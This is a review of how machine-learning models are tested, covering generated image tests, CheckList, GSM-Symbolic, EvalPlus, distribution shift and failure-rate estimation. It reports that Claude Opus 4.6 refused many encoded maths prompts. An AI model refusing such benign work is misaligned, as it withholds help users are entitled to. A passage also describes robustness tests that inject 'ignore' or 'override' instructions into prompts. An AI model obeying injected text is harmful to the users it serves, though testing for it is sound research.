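They also measured a network's uncertainty on such images by repeatedly switching off random neurons and recording how much the class scores varied. The variation was 0.75 for SINVAD's boundary digits and 0.14 for ordinary test digits. This confirms that the images lie near the boundary, but it doesn't show that the boundary is in the wrong place.

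Even a perfect classifier must change its answer somewhere between a 4 and a 9. A count of changed predictions includes these unavoidable changes as well as true failures, so it measures sensitivity to small changes rather than the number of errors.

Researchers can keep ambiguous images without counting them as errors by reporting them separately. In the HyNeA study, Weissl and colleagues let people answer "unsure" and report the share of such answers as an ambiguity score. The "unsure" option also avoids the guessing that a forced choice between ten digits encourages.

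Invalid images can matter too, because a deployed system may receive them. Riccio and Tonella note that a malfunctioning camera could produce corrupted pixels like those that DeepXplore and DLFuzz create. Maryam and colleagues' argument that testers may not need to examine invalid images, because such images cannot be observed in the real world, is therefore too strong for some kinds of damage. *TestifAI* therefore keeps severely altered images and estimates both robustness and validity, so that users can decide which conditions their system has to handle.

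For an unreadable image, though, the system should decline to answer rather than return the seed's label. Dola and colleagues suggest putting a detector in front of the classifier to return an error for images unlike the training data. Testers would then judge the classifier only on images the detector accepts, and test the detector on a much wider range, including images that show no digit.

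## Generated tests for language and code models

High accuracy can hide failures in language models too, and their scores also depend on how the tester made the tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing models that process text. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each.

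A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer, such as the city in a tweet about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer one way, or at least not the other. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make a model rate the tweet as more positive. Invariance and directional tests mostly work on unlabelled text, because they compare the model's answers before and after the change.

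Templates produce many sentences at once. One template for testing negation is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The tester might supply "didn't" and "can't say I" for the first slot, "love" and "like" for the second, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the third. These combine into 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all negative. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 76.4 percent of the tests from this template.

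The table shows failure rates, in percent, for some of the other tests. BERT and RoBERTa are research models that Ribeiro and colleagues trained further on SST-2, a set of labelled film-review sentences. Their validation accuracies were 92.7 and 94.8 percent.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive or negative adjective | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
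| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Place name changed | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Opinion that changed over time | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated neutral statement | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

A 100 percent failure rate here means that a model got one sentence pattern wrong every time. The effect on users depends on how often they write such sentences.

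The last row is also weak evidence of how BERT and RoBERTa handle negation. SST-2 has only positive and negative labels, so the researchers counted an answer as neutral if the model gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds. BERT failed 94.6 percent of the neutral sentences even when they contained no negation.

Models with nearly equal accuracy can fail on different tests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa to recognise when two questions mean the same thing, and they reached accuracies of 91.1 and 91.3 percent. One test paired a question about a person's life before becoming, say, an agent with a question about their life afterwards. BERT wrongly treated every pair as the same question, while RoBERTa made no mistakes.

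The number of bugs found also depends on the tester's tools. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

### Maths questions with new names and numbers

Researchers often compare language models on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. Each template has conditions, for instance that a division must give a whole number, and a worked solution that gives the right answer for any permitted values. They made 50 variants of each question and tested 25 models.

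They also made harder versions by adding clauses that affect the answer, and other versions by adding a clause that does not. In one problem with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table shows accuracy in percent for four models.

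| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Phi-3-mini's scores on the same 100 questions ranged from 18 to 85 percent, depending on how the researchers altered them. Changing names and numbers affected scores much less than adding an irrelevant clause did, and it barely affected GPT-4o's scores.

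Mirzadeh and colleagues also divided the variants into 50 sets, each with one version of every question. Gemma2-9B, a small open model, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. If it always solved certain templates and always failed the rest, it would get the same score on every set, so the new values must have changed whether it got some questions right.

A score on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model's accuracy is 79 percent, its scores on random samples of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3 points. A difference of a few points between the original questions and the variants is therefore weak evidence on its own.

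### Memorised, harder or ambiguous questions

A model may score lower on the variants because it has memorised the originals. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where benchmark questions and answers circulate. A model that has seen a question in training may recall the answer and then fail when the numbers change. Its score on the original questions is then not a validation accuracy, because those questions were not held out from training. The variants would give a better estimate of its ability, and the gap between the two scores would partly measure how inflated the original score was.

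Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that memorisation may explain the drop, but larger numbers can also lower accuracy. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates, and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only 8.

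They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the original questions. To allow for this, they scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. For example, 44 and 58 give 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4. With this adjustment, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. *LPDS* (2026) may have the same problem, because it adds more names and objects to the GSM-Symbolic templates but keeps their number ranges.

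Długosz and colleagues then changed the worked examples in the prompt to see what removed the drop. For phi-2, a small model, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a Python program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that phi-2 had trouble calculating with larger numbers. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

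Writing code does not always help. In another test on GSM-Symbolic, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a method based on running code was the least robust to changed names and numbers. If the model misunderstands the question and writes the wrong program, running it correctly will still carry out the wrong calculation.

The statistical criticism has limits too. With only 100 original questions, a small drop may be real but not statistically significant. Długosz and colleagues also left out the versions with extra clauses, where accuracy fell much more, and tested no model with 30 billion or more parameters. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but doubt that extensive statistical testing adds much to their main argument.

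Those larger drops have other possible explanations. Adding two relevant clauses makes a question harder and changes its answer, so a lower score does not show a lack of robustness. An irrelevant clause should leave the answer the same, but some of these clauses are confusing. One question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might wonder why the question makes it a condition.

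Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten variants of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. These checks can catch faulty questions, but they do not measure how many people would give the intended answer. The same problem arises when deciding whether an altered digit has kept its label.

### Newer models and other kinds of change

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, turned 100 questions into 4,473 tests by changing them in seven ways. Six kinds of change should leave the answer the same: rewording, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. Each has five levels of strength. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should point out the problem.

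For each kind of change, the collapse point is the first level at which accuracy falls below 80 percent of the model's accuracy on the unaltered questions. If acc(*L<sub>k</sub>*) is accuracy at level *k* and *L*<sub>0</sub> stands for the unaltered questions, then

$$\text{CP} = \min\{\,k : \text{acc}(L_k) < 0.80 \times \text{acc}(L_0)\,\}$$

A model that starts at 95 percent collapses when it drops below 76 percent.

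The four models ranged from the small phi4-mini to o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The stronger ones handled rewording, typing errors and formatting changes well. All four performed very poorly when given conflicting instructions. They also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer instead of rejecting the premise, although they reliably detected when essential information was missing.

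Whether the collapse under conflicting instructions is a fault depends on which answer should count as correct. The added sentences range from mild suggestions to commands such as "ignore" or "override", and Golsefid accepts only the answer to the original problem. But a user who adds an instruction may want the model to follow it. The test is more convincing when the added text comes from someone the model should not obey.

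In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used harder questions, taken from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They rewrote the text of each problem in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, mixing in a second problem or writing the letters back and forth across a grid. For nearly all of these, the prompt explained how to recover the original.

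The average drop in accuracy was 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models at the time. It was 47 percent for Qwen3-30B and 53 percent for Nemotron-7B, two smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy dropped by 52 percent, mainly because it refused to process many of the altered prompts. The oracle counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so this figure is a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability.

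Even a strong model's score depended on the type of rewriting. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 percent when the text ran back and forth along the rows of the grid and 65 percent when it ran up and down the columns.

Some of the drop may come from the extra work of decoding the problems, which the model has to do as well as the mathematics. The model also had a limit of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and answers that reached it counted as failures. Golikov and colleagues argue, however, that the problems are no harder than before because a person with pen and paper could easily decode them.

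For the strongest models, the gap has become small for changes in names, numbers, wording and layout. It remains large for many smaller open models. Every model Golsefid tested had trouble with conflicting instructions and impossible premises. Because these studies used different questions and changes, they do not show how fast the gap has shrunk.

### More tests for the same programs

When a language model writes a program, testers usually judge the program by running it. HumanEval, a widely used benchmark, has 164 Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its task. Write *P<sub>i</sub>* for the model's program for task *i*, *R<sub>i</sub>* for a reference solution and *T<sub>i</sub>* for the set of test inputs. With one program for each of *N* tasks, the pass rate is

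$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{t \in T_i}\mathbb{1}[\,P_i(t) = R_i(t)\,]$$

A single failed test makes the product zero. Adding tests can therefore lower the pass rate or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, suspected that HumanEval's tests were too easy. One task is to return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program passed all of HumanEval's tests for this task, even though it sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which does not preserve order.

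The test generator EvalPlus first uses ChatGPT to generate about 30 inputs per task. A program then alters them, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Handwritten conditions remove inputs that a task does not allow, such as a negative number where only positive ones make sense. EvalPlus increased the average to 764 tests per task.

The pass rate fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent for GPT-4 and from 73.2 to 63.4 percent for ChatGPT. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, fell from 71.3 to 67.1 percent and moved ahead of ChatGPT.

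Liu and colleagues also used three methods to select smaller sets of tests. The first uses branch coverage, which measures how many of the alternative paths in a program the tests run. The second selects tests that expose small bugs planted in the reference solution, and the third selects tests that catch wrong programs written by other models. The table shows the results for the same GPT-4 programs.

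| Tests | Average per task | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Selected for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Selected to expose planted bugs | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Selected to catch other models' errors | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All EvalPlus tests | 764.1 | 76.2% |

Adding about four well-chosen tests per task lowered the score by 9.7 points, compared with 12.2 points for the full set. Tests selected for coverage found the fewest errors.

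These drops occurred because the new tests exposed mistakes that the original tests had missed, so the lower pass rate is a better estimate of how many programs are correct. The drops do not measure robustness to changes in the task, because GPT-4 received the same task descriptions and wrote each program only once. In the image studies, by contrast, low accuracy on a test suite usually comes from giving the classifier different images.

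Adding tests helps only if their expected outputs are right. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, or 11 percent. One was missing a pair of brackets and rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date. If that solution supplied the expected output, a correct program would fail the test. The researchers therefore rewrote and tested all the reference solutions before using them. Some task descriptions are also vague about which inputs a program must handle, so a model's program may fail a test because it follows a different but reasonable interpretation.

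### Changing the coding task

A robustness test has to change the description that the model receives. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) defines robustness in code generation as correct and consistent behaviour when prompts differ in form but have the same meaning. Most studies measure it by the change in pass rate. ReCode, a benchmark of this kind described in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), found that models were most sensitive to changes in syntax. Such studies still need thorough tests of the generated programs, because weak tests could miss an error that the new wording caused.

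Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measure how much a description can change before the program a model generates from it behaves differently. Their method replaces words in the description with words close to them in GloVe, a language resource in which nearby words usually appear in similar contexts. It then gives the new descriptions to the model in order of their distance from the original, stopping when the model writes a program that behaves differently from its first one.

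If *t* is the original description, *x* an altered one and *M* the model, the distance to the first failure is

$$\Delta(t) = \min\{\,\|x - t\| : M(x) \text{ behaves differently from } M(t)\,\}$$

The robustness score is the average of this distance over all tasks. The method also records the last description before the failure, because sentences do not vary continuously and there may be a gap between that description and the one that failed. It needed only about 14 or 15 model queries per task.

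Paul and colleagues tested four models on 900 Java tasks. On average, the program changed after they replaced two or three words with their second- or third-closest neighbours. The models were less robust on tasks with more complex solutions, and on advanced topics such as multi-threading, where a program does several things at once.

The score depends on how the tester measures distance. When a language model rated the similarity of the descriptions, Gemini Pro 1.0 was significantly more robust than each of the other three models. Most other measures, such as counting changed letters or comparing word sequences, did not confirm this result.

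The replacements often change the meaning. One original task is to replace a specified character with another character. An altered version contains the phrase "specified protagonist while another character", because "protagonist" is close to "character" in GloVe. Paul and colleagues allow such mistakes because users also choose wrong words, but few programmers would make this one. A model that writes a different program may have followed the altered description reasonably well.

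The oracle also compares each program with the model's own first attempt, not with a correct solution. If the first program was wrong and a change of wording leads to a correct one, the method records a failure. The score therefore measures how consistent a model is, not how often it is right.

Paul and colleagues last revised their paper in November 2026, but they tested much older models (Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon). The finding about two or three words may not hold for current coding models. Finding out would require running the same test on them, using descriptions that people have checked for meaning.

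## What the two kinds of accuracy predict about use

Developers measure accuracy before release to judge how a model will do afterwards. Validation accuracy is often a good guide to which of several models will do best, but a much poorer guide to how often a particular model will be wrong.

MNIST provides unusually clean evidence because most of its original test set went missing. Its creators prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s but released only 10,000, which researchers used to compare classifiers for 25 years. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the other 50,000 from the original handwriting archive. A LeNet-5 misclassified 0.82 percent of the public digits and 1.08 percent of the lost ones, an error rate about a third higher, but the classifiers' ranking stayed broadly the same.

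Rankings hold up better because both classifiers see the same images. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out in the comparison. Write *n*<sub>12</sub> for the number of images that only classifier 1 gets wrong and *n*<sub>21</sub> for the number that only classifier 2 gets wrong. Classifier 1 is worse, with 95 percent confidence, if

$$n_{12} - n_{21} \ge 1.7\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}$$

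In an example by Yadav and Bottou, one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 images and another makes 170. There are 40 images that only the weaker classifier gets wrong and 10 that only the stronger one gets wrong, a difference of 30. The formula requires a difference of 12 to conclude that the stronger classifier is better, and that conclusion would hold even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons on the same images. After only 50 experiments, however, the margin of error for the weaker classifier's own error rate is 0.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.3-point gap between the two classifiers.

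### New photographs of the same things

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the original sources and following the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Every model they tested did worse on the new images.

| Model | Data set | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
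|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Write *L<sub>S</sub>* for the error on the original test images and *L<sub>D</sub>* for the error on the distribution behind them. *L<sub>S′</sub>* and *L<sub>D′</sub>* are the same quantities for the new images. Then

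$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The last bracket is sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point for 10,000 images. The first bracket measures how far researchers had tuned their models to the original test images. Each extra point of accuracy on the original images came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. If tuning explained the drop, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

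The remaining explanation is the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models recovered their original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. A detail of how people select photographs can therefore shift every score by more than ten points while barely changing the models' ranking.

The more accurate models lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but this is less reassuring for someone who needs to know how often a model fails. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate almost tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent, while that of the much less accurate random-features model less than doubled, from 14.4 to 26.9 percent.

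### Straight lines and their exceptions

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern under larger changes, such as satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera sites. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to transformers. Many of the results fell close to a straight line once they applied the function Φ<sup>−1</sup> to both accuracies, which stretches the scale near 100 percent:

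$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{val}}) + b$$

The line explained 99.7 percent of the variation among 1,060 models on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, 99.0 percent on foggy CIFAR-10 images and 98.4 percent on the satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line.

Such close fits depend partly on the wide range of models. They are little help in choosing between models with almost the same validation accuracy, like the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained. The slope also differs between changes in the data, so a developer has to test some models on the new data before using the line to predict how accurate others will be on it.

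Miller and colleagues suggest why a line might appear. In their simplified model, each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. In the new data, the class centres move closer together by a factor α and also shift in a random direction, while the clouds widen by a factor γ. For a linear classifier, with high probability,

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{val}})$$

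With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 99 percent validation accuracy gets about 95 percent on the new data, and one with 95 percent gets about 88 percent. This relation requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers, and it can fail to hold if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction. When a test generator uses a network's own scores to find its errors, the shift depends on the network, so there is no reason to expect validation accuracy to predict the network's accuracy on the tests it generates.

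The line can also fail when nobody is searching for inputs that cause errors. In one data set of tissue samples, models with 95 percent validation accuracy scored from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on samples from a new hospital. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary Gaussian noise, the line explained only 44 percent of the variation in accuracy. It explained 93 percent when the noise varied in the same directions as the images, as the simplified model predicts.

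Models with higher validation accuracy can even do worse on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when the training data contain wrong labels and many features irrelevant to the task. Shortcut features can have the same effect by crowding out the more complex features that matter.

A developer can't tell from the validation data alone which of these cases applies. To find out, they need labelled data from the new source, which they can also use to measure the models' accuracy there directly.

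### From a failure count to a failure rate

A failure rate per seed does not measure how often a model will fail in use. Two networks could both fail for every seed even if one gets 1 in 1,000 of users' images wrong and the other gets 1 in 1,000,000 wrong, because a search can find errors that users almost never encounter.

Predicting the number of failures in use requires the probability of failure per query. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the probability that a language model gives an unsafe answer and multiplies it by the expected number of queries. At a probability of 0.1 percent, a million queries would give 1,000 failures. The study ran 90 prompts 100 times each on every model and weighted the prompts equally, so its forecasts apply only to users who send a similar mix. The ratio of failures between models also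 changed with the definition of failure, because broader definitions counted gibberish and answers that should have been refusals.

If the tester knows how common each kind of input is, group results can give a better estimate. Write *w<sub>g</sub>* for the share of inputs in use that belong to group *g*, and *f<sub>g</sub>* for the failure rate measured on that group. The estimated failure rate in use is

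$$\hat{p}_{\text{use}} = \sum_g w_g f_g$$

Overall accuracy is the same weighted average and can hide small groups, but here the tester measures each group separately before combining them. The invented example below uses a suite with 1,000 digits of each kind.

| Group | Share of suite | Share in use | Failures per 1,000 | Contribution to failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 33.3% | 98.0% | 5 | 0.49% |
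| Very thick digits | 33.3% | 1.5% | 100 | 0.15% |
| Barred sevens | 33.3% | 0.5% | 600 | 0.30% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 0.94% |

The suite accuracy is 76.5 percent, but the estimated accuracy in use is 99.06 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. Almost all of that margin comes from the ordinary digits, where the estimate is based on five failures. Testing more barred sevens would therefore make their failure rate more precise but hardly improve the estimate of accuracy in use.

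#### Importance weighting

The same correction works for single inputs. Let *D*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in use, *Q*(*x*) its probability in the suite, and *F*(*x*) equal 1 if the model fails on it and 0 otherwise. For *n* inputs drawn from *Q*, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{use}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{D(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

The ratio is the importance weight. In the example, barred sevens make up a third of the suite and 0.5 percent of use, so each failure on one has a weight of 0.015. A failure on an ordinary digit has a weight of 2.94. The weighted failures add up to 28.2, and dividing by the 3,000 tests gives 0.94 percent again.

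The calculation gives the wrong failure rate if the frequencies are wrong. Suppose the network sorts mail in a country where 5 percent of digits are barred sevens and 93.5 percent are ordinary. The same test results then give a failure rate of 3.6 percent, nearly four times as high. Accurate frequencies are often unavailable. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses frequencies as weights to estimate how reliable language models are. Because there was no real usage data, it assumes that people use a model for each kind of task in proportion to the size of the benchmark for that task.

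Untested groups are another problem because weighting the results cannot correct for them. If 1 percent of inputs belong to an untested group, the true failure rate could be up to one percentage point higher than the estimate from the tested groups. In the example, a one-point increase would roughly double the failure rate.

The tests within a group must also resemble that group's inputs in use. The very thick 7s from RBT4DNN come closer to meeting this condition, because the program draws them without looking for failures. A search that keeps changing thick 7s until the network fails does not meet it. *Q*(*x*) is also usually unknown for such a search, so the tester cannot calculate the importance weights.

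### Looking for failures in real data

Operational testing samples inputs that the system has actually received, so testers don't have to guess the frequencies. People label the sample, and the share of wrong answers estimates the failure rate in use. For an accurate model, most of this labelling goes to inputs that it got right, which *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) gives as a reason to sample failures more often.

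Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, describe DeepEST, a program that does this and then corrects for it. It picks the first image at random. After that, 80 percent of the time it favours images that seem likely to cause an error, for example because the network has low confidence in its answer. The other 20 percent of the time it picks at random, in case the network also makes mistakes on other images.

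The correction gives less weight to images that the program was more likely to pick. In its simplest form, for *n* picks from *N* images, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the network got the image wrong, and π<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of picking that image on a given draw. If every image is equally likely, π<sub>*i*</sub> is 1/*N* and the formula gives the ordinary share of errors.

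One of the tested networks had an accuracy of 99.05 percent on MNIST, with 95 errors on 10,000 images. With 200 labels, random sampling found about 2 of these errors on average, while DeepEST found about 45 when guided by confidence, though its accuracy estimate was slightly less precise. Another version, which also considered how much each image differed from the training data, found only 12 errors, but the average squared error of its accuracy estimate was about an eighth of that for random sampling.

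The correction keeps the estimate right on average but does not always make it more precise. For a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, the squared error of that second version was about twice that of random sampling.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) later compared eight sampling methods. One of the simpler ones picks each image with a probability proportional to the network's lack of confidence. On three MNIST networks with accuracies of 90 to 95 percent, this method found an average of 70 misclassified images among the 200 it selected for labeling, compared with 15 for random sampling. It estimated accuracy about as well as random sampling did.

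Another method first picks a group of images with similar confidence and then an image within that group. Its estimates spiked when the network was confident and wrong. Suppose a tester picks 200 images from a large collection. With equal probabilities, each error adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. An error on an image a hundred times less likely to be picked is weighted to add 50 points. Such large weights balance out over many samples of 200, but a tester usually has only one sample.

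These experiments used benchmark images in place of real operational data because researchers can check the estimates against the true accuracy only if every image is labelled. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which compares sampling methods on 17 code models, relies on fully labelled data for the same reason. The experiments test whether the correction works, but not whether last month's inputs resemble next month's.

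### Predicting combinations of changes

A sample of past inputs may contain few photographs that are blurred, dark and badly framed at once. The number of combinations of such changes to test grows quickly. With three kinds of change and six levels of severity for each, including none, there are 216 combinations. One is the unaltered input, 15 have a single change, 75 have two and 125 have three.

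*TestifAI* runs the 91 tests with at most two changes and predicts the results of the other 125. The simplest prediction assumes that the changes act independently. If a network is right on 90 percent of images after one change, 80 percent after another and 70 percent after a third, its predicted accuracy after all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent. The results for pairs of changes show whether this assumption is reasonable.

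Multiplying a network's accuracies under two separate changes to predict its accuracy under both works only if the network is almost always right on unaltered inputs. One network in the study, which detects objects in street scenes, has an accuracy of 82.2 percent on unaltered inputs. If two changes had no effect, accuracy under each would still be 82.2 percent, and multiplying would wrongly predict 67.6 percent for the pair. Dividing each result by the starting accuracy before multiplying would fix this.

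Changes often interact, so the program trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the results for single changes and pairs. The method was tested on four image tasks and one language task. More than 90 percent of its predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, although this includes the 91 combinations used for training. For the 27 combinations in which all three changes were at severity 3 or higher, none of which were used for training, the error in the predicted average was at most 10.9 points. The method needed 58 percent fewer runs of the tested model than a full test, and up to 83 percent fewer when it stopped each test once the result had stabilized.

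Users can ask for the average accuracy over a chosen range, such as all combinations with strong blur. The average gives every combination equal weight, so predicting accuracy in use still requires knowing how often each one occurs. The predictions can also be wrong when three changes together have an effect that doesn't appear with any two of them. Running a modest number of the three-change tests made the predictions more accurate.

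### Retraining on generated failures

If generated failures reveal real weaknesses, training on them should also help with inputs from other sources. Vekariya and colleagues retrained LeNet-5 on some of the failures they had generated, and its accuracy on the rest rose from under 3 percent to 89 percent. But the same program had generated both sets, so this result doesn't show whether the retraining helps with inputs from other sources.

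In the BayesWarp experiments, Duan and colleagues further trained each of six networks on 1,000 generated failures, then measured its accuracy on the ordinary test images. Accuracy rose for all six, and it rose more than when they used failures from three older programs, ADAPT, SUNTest and NSGen. All the programs supplied the same number of failures, so quantity does not explain the difference.

Label quality might explain the difference. About 7 percent of BayesWarp's failures no longer closely resembled their seed images by an automatic measure of similarity, compared with about 26 percent of ADAPT's and SUNTest's. If the networks were trained on these images with the seeds' labels, some of those labels were probably wrong. The comparison also did not include a network trained for ten more rounds on ordinary images, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the failures rather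 than the extra training.

Neither study tested the retrained networks on failures from a different generator. Making a network more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, a digit network that resisted small worst-case changes did worse than an ordinary network under random noise. A better test would retrain a network on one generator's failures and then test it with several other generators, with people checking the labels.

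### Whether generators rank models alike

Suite accuracy could still help choose a model if different generators agreed on which model is better. The BayesWarp experiments give some evidence on whether they do, though they cover only two networks for each data set. The table shows the number of failures, to the nearest ten, that each program found in the two networks.

| Networks | ADAPT | SUNTest | NSGen | BayesWarp |
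|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 / LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 1,820 / 1,540 | 1,290 / 1,650 | not run | 3,190 / 3,830 |
| VGG16 / ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | not run | 2,090 / 1,980 | 4,120 / 4,090 | 4,750 / 5,260 |
| VGG19 / ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 3,940 / 2,840 | not run | 4,630 / 4,390 | 5,750 / 5,600 |

On MNIST, ADAPT found more failures in LeNet-4, while SUNTest and BayesWarp found more in LeNet-5. The programs' results also conflicted on CIFAR-10. They agreed on ImageNet, but another version of BayesWarp found slightly more failures in ResNet50. Many of the differences are small, and the two networks in each pair have similar validation accuracies, so some disagreement is expected.

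The ranking can also depend on how strict the oracle is. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures of a car's interior. An answer counted as a failure if its score fell below a chosen threshold. At the strictest threshold, GPT-5-Chat and MoonDream2 had the highest failure rates. At thresholds below 0.7, the tests found failures in Gemini-2.5-Flash and MoonDream2 but none in GPT-5-Chat or any other model.

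Nobody appears to have measured well whether different test generators rank models in the same order. In their 2025 survey of coverage-guided testing, Guo and colleagues describe evaluation practices as varied and call for more standardised benchmarks. A convincing study would need dozens of networks with a wide range of accuracies, the same seeds and oracle for every generator, and people to check the failures. The BayesWarp experiments used two models, while Miller and colleagues used hundreds for many of their comparisons.
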